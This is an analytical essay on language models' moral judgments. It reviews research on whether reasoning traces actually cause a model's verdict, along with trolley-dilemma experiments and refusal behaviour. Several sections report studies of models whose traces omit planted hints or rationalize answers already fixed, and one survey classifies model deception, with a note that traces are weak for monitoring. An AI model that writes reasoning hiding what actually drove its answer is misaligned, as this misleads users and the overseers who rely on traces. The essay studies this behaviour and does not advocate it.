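Some instant answers are refusals rather than moral judgments. Developers train chatbots not to assist with violence, and a question about pushing a man to his death can trigger that training. "I can't help with this" is about what the chatbot should write, not whether the person on the bridge should push him. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that on some versions of these dilemmas the models mostly refused to answer or gave a non-utilitarian answer.

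Refusals and other evasions can distort an experiment's results. Of the 31 trolley responses that Dasdan and colleagues collected, 19 recommended intervening, one recommended against it, and 11 made no definite recommendation. A researcher who counted everything except a "yes" as deontological would report 12 deontological verdicts instead of one.

Trained refusals are probably the instant answers most like Greene's emotional alarm, because they are quick, respond to particular subjects and leave little room for negotiation. They may also have a simple internal trigger. According to Reblitz-Richardson's *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. But such a refusal is not evidence about whether pushing the man is wrong, so it contains no moral verdict to debunk.

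### Looking for two processes inside a model

Greene now describes his two processes as emotional and rational rather than fast and slow. Two such processes could in principle compete inside a network before it produces a word. Several studies from 2026 have looked for internal differences between reasoning from rules and reasoning from consequences, but none tested for an emotional process.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some questions cited a social rule and asked whether an action was acceptable, and others asked the model to consider the outcomes. One internal direction tracked this framing, and another, nearly independent direction tracked whether the action was acceptable. Steering the models along the framing direction changed their answers. In one model, it raised accuracy from four in ten to seven in ten on rule-framed questions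 whose consequence-framed versions had the opposite correct answer. Accuracy on the consequence-framed versions stayed at eight in ten.

The framing direction may reflect little more than the wording of the question. On 32 newly written items, the probe identified the framing 59% of the time, while a simple keyword search was right 75% of the time. When the prompt was neutral, the direction didn't predict whether the model would reason from rules or from consequences. Removing the two directions had almost no selective effect on the model's judgments, so those judgments apparently don't depend on them.

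Xu and Sun ran a stricter test. They recorded each model's internal state under a neutral instruction and under an instruction to apply Kantian ethics, and used the difference to build a Kantian vector. They built a utilitarian vector the same way. Then they steered the models with each vector on new cases, and another model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each theory.

Naming a theory in the prompt moved the gap between the two scores by 0.75 to 1 in that theory's favour. In the main experiment, the two vectors moved both scores in much the same way, and the average difference between their effects was reliably below 0.083. They sometimes produced the same answer word for word.

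The geometry helps explain why. Any two vectors can be written as

v(Kantian) = s + d and v(utilitarian) = s − d,

where s is what they share and d is what separates them. Here d made up only 5 to 8% of each vector's squared length. The shared part resembled the effect of an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical theory. The method can separate other things, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone did move answers in different directions.

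This is evidence against a simple Kantian switch and a separate utilitarian one. It is weaker evidence against Greene's two processes, because someone who applies Kant's theory on request is using what Greene would call controlled reasoning, whereas the automatic alarm he describes involves no theory. The models were also small, and the main experiment used only eight test cases, though 24 more in follow-ups gave similar results. The two models that scored the answers agreed only weakly about how Kantian the answers were.

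*Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) comes closest to finding two competing pathways. In three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, the researchers found layers where the same components carried information relevant to both deontology and utilitarianism but fed into partly different units for each. Blocking the path to one theory's units made the model reason more in terms of the other. However, the researchers chose those units by their association with the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism", and they mainly measured which theory the model named. The pathways might therefore control the words a model uses to justify its judgment more than the judgment itself. The researchers also report a human evaluation that supports their method, but a change in how a model argues still wouldn't show that an emotional process competes with a rational one.

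A further study, by Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for conflict directly in models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained one probe on examples about duties and another on utilitarian examples, then calculated a conflict score for each case:

C = |p₁ − p₂| × min(c₁, c₂).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two probes assign, and c = 2|p − 0.5| is each probe's confidence. If the probes give 0.9 and 0.2, their confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, and the conflict score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Models gave less consistent answers when the score was high, as one would expect if two tendencies were competing. But harder cases could cause both the probes' disagreement and the models' inconsistency, and the probes relied partly on the surface form of the examples.

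Even if the conflict is real, both sides arise before the model writes any reasoning, so the conflict isn't between an instant verdict and a reasoning trace. There is also no sign that one side is emotional. Other work suggests more than two overlapping moral concerns. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six of them in small models that had only learned to predict text, and found six distinct but related directions. The same study used 300 short dilemmas, such as one about a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models represent "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". However, the probes were trained only to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they could have missed a stored verdict.

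Nothing in these studies closely resembles Greene's two competing processes. A counterpart to the research on brain damage would provide better evidence. If disabling one component made a model approve of the push but did not change its other answers, including its answer to the switch case, that component would look much more like an emotional alarm.

### Intuition as learned competence

Some defenders of human intuition accept that it is automatic but deny that this makes it crude. Railton argues that feelings belong to a flexible learning system that builds expectations from experience. An experienced driver may feel uneasy about a junction before she can say why, and her unease can be well founded. On this view, a person's recoil from the push might reflect a lot of learning about what people who shove strangers are like.

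This defence seems well suited to language models, which learn from far more written cases than anyone could read. Scale may also remove some crude reactions, since emotional words generally changed the larger models' ratings less in Saim and Jiang's study. But Railton's driver learns from what happens at junctions, whereas a model learns mostly from what people write and what raters like, so more training may only make it better at predicting moral opinion.

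Skilled people also often notice when a case is strange. Xu and colleagues found that probes trained on one kind of moral example stayed confident when they failed on another. The researchers infer that the models' internal representations lack a reliable signal that a case is unusual. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the probes' confidence, not the confidence of the models' answers. But if the inference is right, an instant verdict on the hospital case could seem as sure as one about lying to a friend.

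Gigerenzer defends intuition on different grounds. He thinks simple shortcuts can beat calculation when they suit the situation, because they ignore misleading detail. For example, a fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, without working out where the ball will land.

A network with billions of parameters isn't simple in this sense, and it may pick up irrelevant details that a simple rule would ignore. Only Gigerenzer's requirement that a shortcut suit its environment applies to the network. Greene can accept this requirement because he objects to intuitions used outside the conditions that shaped them. Both defences give us reason to trust instant verdicts on familiar problems, but little reason to trust them on new ones.

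### What the debunking argument needs

Instant verdicts have three of the six marks of an automatic intuition, since they are fast, their steps are hidden from the user, and past training shaped them. They have emotional force only in the limited sense that emotional words and induced states can change them. Instant verdicts in general are neither limited to a narrow domain nor resistant to argument within a conversation, though trained refusals can be both.

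The debunking argument doesn't depend on most of these marks. It would still apply to a slow, unemotional disposition that covered every subject, provided training had shaped it on cases unlike the present one. The only mark it requires is dependence on past feedback, which is the one that most clearly holds for instant verdicts. It also requires that the feedback didn't track right answers to problems of this kind, and that a single pass through the network can't make up for this by responding well to what is new in the case. No experiment described here establishes the second of these claims, and a large model may combine familiar considerations quite well without writing anything down.

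## Whether the reasoning trace causes the answer

Reasoning can make a model's verdict more reliable only if it affects the verdict. Researchers have tested whether it does since 2023, mostly on mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They change the question, the trace or the network's internal state, and see whether the answer changes too. No single test can distinguish all three causal structures that could have produced the hospital verdict.

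### Leaving out a cause and inventing one

A model can misreport what produced its answer by leaving out something that influenced the answer or by giving a reason that had no influence. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between omission and fabrication in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, which classifies the ways language models mislead people. They define deception as output that systematically gives people false beliefs, so a trace can be deceptive without intent. In their view, unfaithful traces typically arise because training rewarded explanations that sounded plausible.

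Suppose two things led the model to side with the wife in the hospital case: nobody had tested the program on decisions to end treatment, and the user had opened with the couple's long marriage. A trace that mentions only the lack of testing is incomplete, but the reason it gives did affect the answer. If only the mention of the marriage had affected the answer, the same trace would give a reason that played no part in it.

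Omissions are harder to notice, because the reader has to think of the missing factor. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, for deception in language models and found that all of them test for fabrication but only 18% test for omission. Omission is difficult to measure because someone has to specify what the model should have mentioned. Researchers who study reasoning traces avoid this problem by planting a factor themselves, so they know what the trace should mention.

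### Planted hints and opposite questions

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions. An experimenter then asks them again, adding a note to each that a professor favours option B, and 30 answers switch to B. Only four switch to B when the questions are repeated without the note, so the note accounts for about 26 of the 30 switches. If the model mentions the note in only five of those 30 traces, most of the traces omit a cause of the switch.

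Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Biasing features of the prompt influenced the models' answers, and the models justified those answers without mentioning the bias. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, added hints to benchmark questions and measured how often reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 disclosed using them. The rate was often below 20%. Other research has found that reasoning models are more faithful than ordinary ones, but they clearly don't report everything they rely on.

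These experiments provide less evidence about whether models invent the reasons they give. A model that follows a hint may also have relied on the reasons it wrote down. The hint may even have influenced the answer through the trace, by making some reasons more likely to come up. And a hint gives the model an answer it doesn't have to work out, so traces may be less complete in these experiments than they are without a hint.

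Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful traces under ordinary prompts. They asked questions in opposite forms, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. A model that says yes to both has contradicted itself, so some of the reasons in its traces must be bad. One such contradiction could be chance, but models leaned systematically towards yes or towards no and wrote traces to justify the resulting answers. The form of the question apparently influenced the answers, although it wasn't among the reasons in the traces.

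This method suits ethics because it doesn't require an answer key. An experimenter could ask in one conversation whether it is permissible to push the man off the footbridge and in another whether it is wrong to do so. If both answers are yes, at least one of the two arguments fails. Consistent answers would prove much less, since both could come from a verdict the model reached before it wrote either trace.

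### Judging a trace by reading it

People who use a model for advice usually can't run experiments on it, so they have to judge the trace by reading it. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked two experts to judge more than 1,000 traces from four models, on questions about logic, general facts, mathematics and biology. The experts considered the trace unfaithful for 185 of the 790 correct answers (23%) and 204 of the 393 wrong answers (52%). More accurate models were not always more faithful. On the mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 88.6% right and Llama 3.1-8B got 75.3%, but the experts considered 26% of Qwen's traces unfaithful, compared with 22% of Llama's.

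The experts looked for visible signs, such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations, because they couldn't observe the model's internal reasoning. They agreed closely, but the signs could still be misleading. A model may have carried out a step internally without writing it down, and a rationalization can have no gaps.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that gives a reason to distrust such signs. They showed a model a question and a finished answer and had it write the reasoning in between, which is one way to produce training examples. At each point in the trace, they measured how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about the next token. When they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, fewer of the answer's distinctive words appeared in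 the trace, but the answer's influence on the writing increased.

Peng and colleagues compare this to people trying not to think about something, who have to keep it in mind to avoid it. Their experiment shows that a trace can read like an open inquiry even when a known conclusion guides it throughout. It can't show how often a model starts with an answer of its own, because the researchers supplied the answers.

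### Cutting and corrupting the trace

A more direct test is to hold the question q fixed, vary the trace r, and see whether the probability of the answer, P(a | q, r), changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They made models answer before finishing their traces, or inserted mistakes into the traces and let the models continue. Larger models' answers sometimes did not depend on their traces.

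A model can fail this test of faithfulness because it is good at the task. Suppose a model can answer a question correctly without reasoning first, and an experimenter plants a mistake in its trace. The model can either give the right answer, as it would have anyway, or the wrong answer that follows from the mistake. Most users would prefer the right answer, but a model that gives it isn't following its trace and so fails the test.

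Some problems are too hard for a network to solve without writing down intermediate results, and on those problems the answer depends on the trace. A defender of reasoning traces could therefore argue that experiments in which the trace didn't affect the answer used questions that were too easy, and that their results shouldn't worry anyone who relies on traces for hard problems.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether the effect of a trace depends on difficulty. They started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. In some cases they altered a number or swapped an operation, such as plus for minus. In others they confidently asserted a wrong answer, ruled out the right one, reversed a conclusion, added a misleading analogy or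 denied a fact. The main results come from 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google.

| Questions | Model's normal accuracy | Planted error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The table alone is weak evidence because at first only the mathematics questions had errors in numbers and operations. Jia and Mu then added the missing combinations. Verbal errors in school mathematics led to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time, while numerical errors in multistep arithmetic, one of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, led to one 64.5% of the time. Task difficulty therefore mattered much more than the kind of error. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same general pattern.

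In a third model, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, planted errors led to wrong answers less often and difficulty made less difference. The model may have noticed the errors and corrected them, as good reasoning should, or it may have ignored the trace. The researchers had another language model classify recoveries as silent or explicitly corrected, but the share of Gemma's recoveries classified as silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded the instructions. Only the count of wrong answers is reliable, since two people who checked 500 continuations by hand never disagreed about which ones had carried the error through.

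So the reply from difficulty has good support in small models. But it only supports the claim that the trace influences the answer, and that influence can be bad as well as good. On the tasks where Gemma most needed its trace, it was also most likely to follow a mistake in it. Jia and Mu point out that this makes traces less useful for monitoring a model. On easy tasks the trace reveals little about the answer, and on hard ones an error may already have spread by the time someone notices it.

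### An answer that exists before the trace

If a model's answer is fixed before its reasoning trace begins, researchers should be able to find that answer inside the network at that point. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such answers in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using four sets of yes-or-no questions. Three sets covered possible anachronisms (such as a soldier at Iwo Jima with an iPhone), short logic puzzles, and the plausibility of statements about sport. The fourth covered moral judgments about whether an everyday act, such as "telling on people", was appropriate.

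The researchers recorded the network's internal numbers at the last token before the trace. They averaged these numbers over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

To predict the answer to a new question, they measured how closely the internal numbers pointed in the direction w. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

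They also changed the traces for 50 correct answers from each model on each set of questions. In one test, they replaced the trace with an ellipsis and had the model answer straight away. In the other, they made small edits so that the trace implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five models.

| Questions | AUC before the trace | Answer changed without trace | Answer changed with false trace |
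|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Everyday acts (moral) | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |

The answers were hardest to predict for the logic puzzles, where writing out the steps helped most. Gemma 2 9B solved 65.4% of the puzzles without a trace and 89.6% with one. This fits the reply from difficulty, since the model seems to have worked out part of the answer while it wrote. The removal test fits that reply less well, because deleting the trace changed few answers to the puzzles. That may be because the four examples of worked reasoning still in the prompt made it easier to answer without a trace.

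An answer can be predictable without being fixed. Almost any sensible way of thinking about "keeping things clean", one of the everyday acts, leads to the conclusion that it is appropriate, so the answer of someone who deliberated honestly would be predictable too. Cox and colleagues think their method detects general concepts, such as implausibility, rather than a stored "yes" or "no".

To test whether the direction w affects the answer, the researchers steered each model along it as the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. For example, Qwen 2.5 1.5B originally judged telling on people inappropriate. Steered towards "yes", it supported the opposite verdict by falsely equating telling on people with whistleblowing, which it called commendable. In other cases the reasons stayed sound but the conclusion didn't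 follow from them. Gemma 2 2B correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

The lime case suggests that an internal preference can affect the answer without acting through the written reasons. But the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed it directly towards the word "yes" or "no". To find out how much of the effect came from a belief the model held in advance, they would have to stop steering before the model began its final answer.

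The same experiment gave a different result for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Its answers were much harder to predict before the trace, except on anachronisms, and steering it changed hardly more answers than a push in an unrelated direction did. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models reach more of their answers within the trace because reinforcement learning rewarded useful traces. The result comes from one model and one steering method, but it is a reason not to assume that the newest systems rationalize as much as small chat models do.

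### Strong first answers and one-sided traces

A model may also have a leaning that is more or less strong, and Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how this affects what it writes. They first recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer option when it answered directly. Their measure of uncertainty, for n options, was

H = −(1 / log n) Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ,

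which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it finds all options equally likely. With two options, a split of 0.7 to 0.3 gives 0.88, and a split of 0.95 to 0.05 gives 0.29. They then compared this number with features of the trace that the model wrote for the same question.

Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about common sense, social situations, practical knowledge and mathematics. The detailed analysis covers Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When the model's confidence in its direct answer was high, its reasoning traces were shorter, contained more support for the favoured option and fewer reasons against the others, and led back to the direct answer more often than when its confidence was low.

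This looks like the confirmation bias that psychologists have described in people, but the study only measured correlations. Confident answers often come on easy questions, which need less discussion. The pattern also held when Mistral was confidently wrong, which looks more like bias. A reasoning trace seldom corrected those wrong answers, and Mistral's overall accuracy on these questions fell slightly with reasoning, from 71.1% to 69.0%.

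Wan and colleagues also had four stronger models judge which answer each trace supported. Mistral's final answer usually matched their judgments, even on questions where its first answer was confidently wrong. One explanation is that the first leaning shaped the trace and the trace then led to the answer. If so, the trace would be biased but would still be a cause of the answer. In the hospital case, a model that leaned towards the wife might produce a trace containing only objections to the program, and those objections might then lead it to an answer in her favor. New evidence about the program could still change the model's answer, so the trace would be more useful to the doctor than purely invented reasons. But he'd have to supply the considerations the model had left out.

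### Why difficulty means something else in ethics

The reply from difficulty is weaker for moral questions, because a model rarely needs a trace to reach a moral verdict. When judging everyday acts, the five models in the study by Cox and colleagues did about as well without a trace as with one. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, matched the expected answer 87.0% of the time without reasoning and 86.4% with it. Deleting the trace almost never changed the verdict. The questions were very simple, but a model can answer "yes" or "no" to the footbridge case just as quickly.

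Some moral problems do contain a part that needs working out. Suppose that 30% of patients like the one in the hospital case would refuse further treatment. The program correctly identifies 90% of them, but also predicts refusal for 20% of the others. When it predicts refusal, the chance that it is right is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41,

or about 66%. A small model would probably need written steps to get this figure. But it doesn't need the figure to side with the wife. It could calculate correctly, having favoured her from the start, and then write that 66% isn't high enough. Had the figure been 85%, it might have written the same thing. The trace would be necessary for the calculation and have no influence on the verdict.

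A trace can also influence an answer without being necessary for it. Jia and Mu measured difficulty by how often the model gets such questions right, and a question can be difficult in this sense for different reasons. Among the knowledge questions, planted errors led to a wrong answer 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology and 53.7% of the time in a subject called global facts. Writing out more steps doesn't help much with a fact the model never learned. The model probably followed the planted errors in global facts because it had no confident answer of its own.

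A hard moral dilemma may be difficult in the same way. It requires no long calculation, but the model may have no strong leaning, so whatever it writes in the trace could decide the verdict. That would fit Haidt's view of private reasoning and Greene's advice about unfamiliar problems. But with no strong leaning to counter them, mistakes in the trace would carry over into the verdict too. If the model happened to write that families always know best, that sentence could decide the hospital case.

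### Changing the trace in a moral case

Few experiments have altered the trace in a moral case. The study of everyday acts is one, and *MoReBench* includes another, with much harder questions. Its researchers used the 30 dilemmas for which moral philosophy experts had written arguments of about 500 words on both sides. They recorded which of two actions each model chose after its own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with an expert's argument and let the model choose again.

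| Model | Choice changed after an opposing argument | Choice changed after an agreeing argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 80.7% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 92.3% | 9.6% |
| Third model | 84.0% | 1.3% |

(The third model named in the paper's text differs from the one in its results table.) The agreeing arguments serve as a control, showing that the models didn't change their answers merely because someone else's words had replaced their own.

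*MoReBench* concludes that reasoning traces are probably faithful in this setting, but its experiment shows only that an inserted argument can determine a model's choice. Faithfulness requires that the model's own reasoning did so. A model might lean towards one action, write a trace to support it and choose it, yet still switch when an experimenter replaces the trace with a good argument for the other side. And if the experts stated their conclusions, the model may simply have repeated them.

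Still, the figures show that changing the trace can change the verdict. Opposing arguments changed at least 80% of the choices here, compared with 10–38% for false traces about everyday acts. Several differences might explain the gap. The dilemmas were harder, so the models may have had weaker leanings. The inserted text was much longer and more persuasive than a few small edits. The models were also larger, and at least some were trained to reason. Making small edits to the models' own traces on the same 30 dilemmas would help to separate these explanations.

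### When the reasons and the choice don't match

Another approach leaves the trace as it is and compares the reasons a model gives with the action it chooses. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas. These included the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife's life. The researchers posed each dilemma in three ways, telling the model to respond directly, to reason step by step first, or to answer as a moral philosopher.

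The researchers had other language models classify the responses using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At the lowest stages, people reason about punishment and self-interest. At the middle stages they appeal to social expectations and rules, and at stages 5 and 6 they appeal to abstract principles such as universal rights. About half of adults reason mainly at stage 4 and about 20% at the top two stages, according to the figures the researchers use. The models' responses were 86% at the top two stages and 10% at stage 4. These shares hardly varied with the dilemma or how the researchers asked.

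A response's reasons usually matched its choice of action. The association between the stage of the reasons and the action chosen was 0.61, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models regularly combined stage 5 or 6 arguments with actions that the researchers considered more typical of stage 3 or 4. This mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking. The researchers call it "moral decoupling" and suggest that training taught the models to talk like mature moral thinkers without the reasoning that such talk normally expresses.

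If a model argued that Heinz should steal the drug and then chose not to steal it, its stated reasons clearly wouldn't have produced its choice. Kasat and colleagues measured something less clear-cut. Kohlberg's stages describe the reasons people give, and people at the same stage can choose opposite actions. Someone at the highest stage might say that Heinz should steal because life matters more than property, or that he shouldn't because everyone has an equal claim to the drug. An argument from principle followed by a law-abiding choice may therefore be coherent. The study also relies on language models for its classifications, and the researchers acknowledge that future work should check these against human ones.

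The study also can't show what caused a choice. When asked the direct question, the model may have chosen first and explained afterwards, in which case its explanation isn't evidence about reasoning that comes before an answer. Where the reasons match the choice, the model may have picked the reasons to suit it. The researchers acknowledge that they would need evidence from inside the models to confirm their explanation.

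The "actions" were also only hypothetical choices, and a model that recommends honesty might still lie when it has a task to complete. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas in which honesty has a downside, has the same limitation. It tested whether models recommend deception, which is easier to control, so it couldn't show what they would do under stress.

Kasat and colleagues propose a sharper test that uses pairs of dilemmas in which the most high-minded response conflicts with the correct action. The test requires agreement about which action is correct, which disputed cases lack. An experimenter could avoid this problem by supplying the principle. She might tell the model that only the patient's wishes count, give it strong evidence of what he wanted, and add a moving description of his wife's grief. If the model endorsed the principle in its trace but then sided with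 the wife against his wishes, something other than its stated reason would have determined its answer.

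## Whether reasoning moves models towards consequentialist verdicts

Reasoning traces sometimes change a model's moral verdicts. Greene's theory implies that they should make those verdicts more consequentialist, if a model's instant verdict is like a person's emotional reaction. Reasoning should then make a model more willing to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge, but make little difference to the switch case, where the quick answer is already "yes". A general rise in "yes" answers would fit the theory less well than a rise on the footbridge case alone.

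### A "utilitarian turn"?

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, looked for a shift towards consequentialist verdicts in two OpenAI models, citing Greene's work as a reason to expect one. GPT-4o answers without first writing a reasoning trace, while o1-mini, released a few months later, is a reasoning model. The researchers put each question to each model 1,000 times. They named the case, asked "Should I pull the lever?" or "Should I push the person off the bridge?", and required a yes or no and the number of people who would die.

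| Case and model | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Switch, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

The reasoning model gave far more utilitarian answers to both questions. Pfeffer and colleagues wrote of a "utilitarian turn" and asked whether more logical models tend towards utilitarian arithmetic because respect for personal rights is harder to put into practice. They presented their study as a call for more research because they had tried only one wording of each case.

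Their figures don't quite match what Greene's theory predicts. The gap between the models was larger on the switch case (58 percentage points) than on the footbridge case (40 points), although the switch case shouldn't provoke a strong emotional response. Something other than a lack of reasoning may have kept GPT-4o from approving of flipping the switch.

Johannes Himmelreich investigated this in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* He repeated the experiment in March 2026 with the same version of GPT-4o, a smaller non-reasoning model called GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. (OpenAI had retired o1-mini, and o3-mini is its closest successor.) He then put four wordings of each case to each model, 100 times per wording. One was the original. Another asked for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No". A third described the case in full instead of naming it, and a fourth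 asked whether the action was "morally permissible" instead of "Should I?". The models approved of the switch at these rates:

| Model | Original | Order reversed | Case described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |

On the last two wordings, all four models approved almost every time, with or without reasoning. Himmelreich concludes that GPT-4o's low approval rate on the original wording came from safety refusals, not from a deontological view. On that wording, 69 of its 100 replies refused or gave no clear answer. He thinks the request for advice ("Should I?") triggered this behaviour.

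Refusals explain much of the original gap but probably not all of it. GPT-4o gave a plain "no" to almost a third of the switch requests in the original study. The fully described version also asked "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o approved every time, so that phrase alone can't trigger a refusal. When Himmelreich tried a further wording, "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o avoided the question only 3 times in 100 but answered "no" 59 times, so the wording apparently affected its clear answers too. His main conclusion still holds, because GPT-4o approved at least 99 times out of 100 on two wordings and can evidently reach the consequentialist verdict without a reasoning trace.

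Even the same wording produced different results on different days. On 5 March, GPT-4o approved of the switch in 30.3% of 1,000 runs, with little change during the session. Nine days later, the same version approved in 14% of runs. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or other software around the model.

### The footbridge difference

The footbridge results give the prediction more support. The table shows how often each model approved of the push, with the rate of outright refusals in brackets.

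| Model | Original | Order reversed | Case described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% (2%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 92% (0%) |
| o3-mini | 2% (86%) | 2% (52%) | 71% (0%) | 53% (0%) |
| o3 | 5% (55%) | 6% (28%) | 43% (30%) | 9% (3%) |

When Himmelreich described the footbridge case in full, both reasoning models often approved, while the other two models never did. All four approved of the switch case when it was also described in full, so the results with this wording show the pattern Greene's theory predicts. The original wording hid most of the difference between the models because the reasoning models usually refused to answer. In 28 replies in the original study, o1-mini treated the footbridge question as a real crisis and directed the user to mental health services.

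But GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason before answering, has the highest approval rate in the table. It called the push permissible in 92% of runs. Himmelreich is unsure how to interpret this model's answers. On the switch case, it chose "Yes" 91 times in 100 even when he had reversed the labels so that "Yes" meant leaving the lever alone. A bias towards "yes" can't fully explain its answers, though, since it almost always said "no" to the other three footbridge wordings.

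Someone can consistently think an act is permissible without thinking they should do it, which might explain GPT-4o-mini's answers. The answers from o3 are more puzzling, because if you should push the man, then pushing him is permissible. Yet o3 told the user to push in 43% of runs when the prompt described the case, and called the push permissible in only 9% of runs with the other wording, which did not describe the case. The missing description may explain the gap.

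OpenAI has since superseded all four models, and newer ones may answer differently. The footbridge results show only that these two reasoning models approved far more often than the two non-reasoning models on one of the four wordings, and slightly more often on another.

### Reasons and verdicts can move in different directions

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) examined models' reasons as well as their verdicts, because a verdict alone reveals little about what a model considered. They wrote 640 trolley-like dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. Each group had one to five people, who varied in age, gender, fitness and social status. In one condition the models reasoned step by step before choosing, and in the other they chose first and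 explained afterwards.

Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight counted as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or saving whoever will contribute most in future. Eight counted as deontological, such as treating everyone equally, protecting the vulnerable or picking at random. The researchers then calculated

G = (share of consequentialist reasons) − (share of deontological reasons),

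so that a response with three consequentialist reasons and one deontological one gets 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. For dilemmas with groups of different sizes, they also scored how far the model favoured the larger group, from 0 (never saved it) to 1 (always saved it). The averages across all the models were:

| Order | G, from −1 to 1 | Favouring the larger group, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice first, explanation after | 0.230 | 0.641 |
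| Reasoning first, choice after | 0.052 | 0.792 |

Samway and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces tend to favour deontological principles, while explanations given after the choice lean consequentialist. The averages clearly support the claim about explanations. The traces were less consequentialist than the explanations, but they were not mostly deontological. Their average was slightly above zero, which is close to an even split. Several models did lean deontological when they reasoned first, including Qwen3-32B at −0.23.

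The table also shows that models that reasoned first gave fewer consequentialist reasons but saved the larger group more often, which seems contradictory. The researchers briefly mention a choice between five criminals and one doctor that suggests how both can happen. A model that has to choose at once might save the doctor and then explain that doctors help many people, which is a consequentialist reason for saving fewer lives. A model that reasons first might write that a criminal's life is worth as much as a doctor's and so save the five. Treating everyone equally counts as a deontological reason in this scheme, yet models that cited it more often also tended to favour the larger group.

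The researchers suspect that models forced to choose before reasoning rely on associations with traits such as age or status, and then justify the choice by its good results. Their data fit this account but don't test it, because the researchers didn't examine the models' internals or edit the reasoning.

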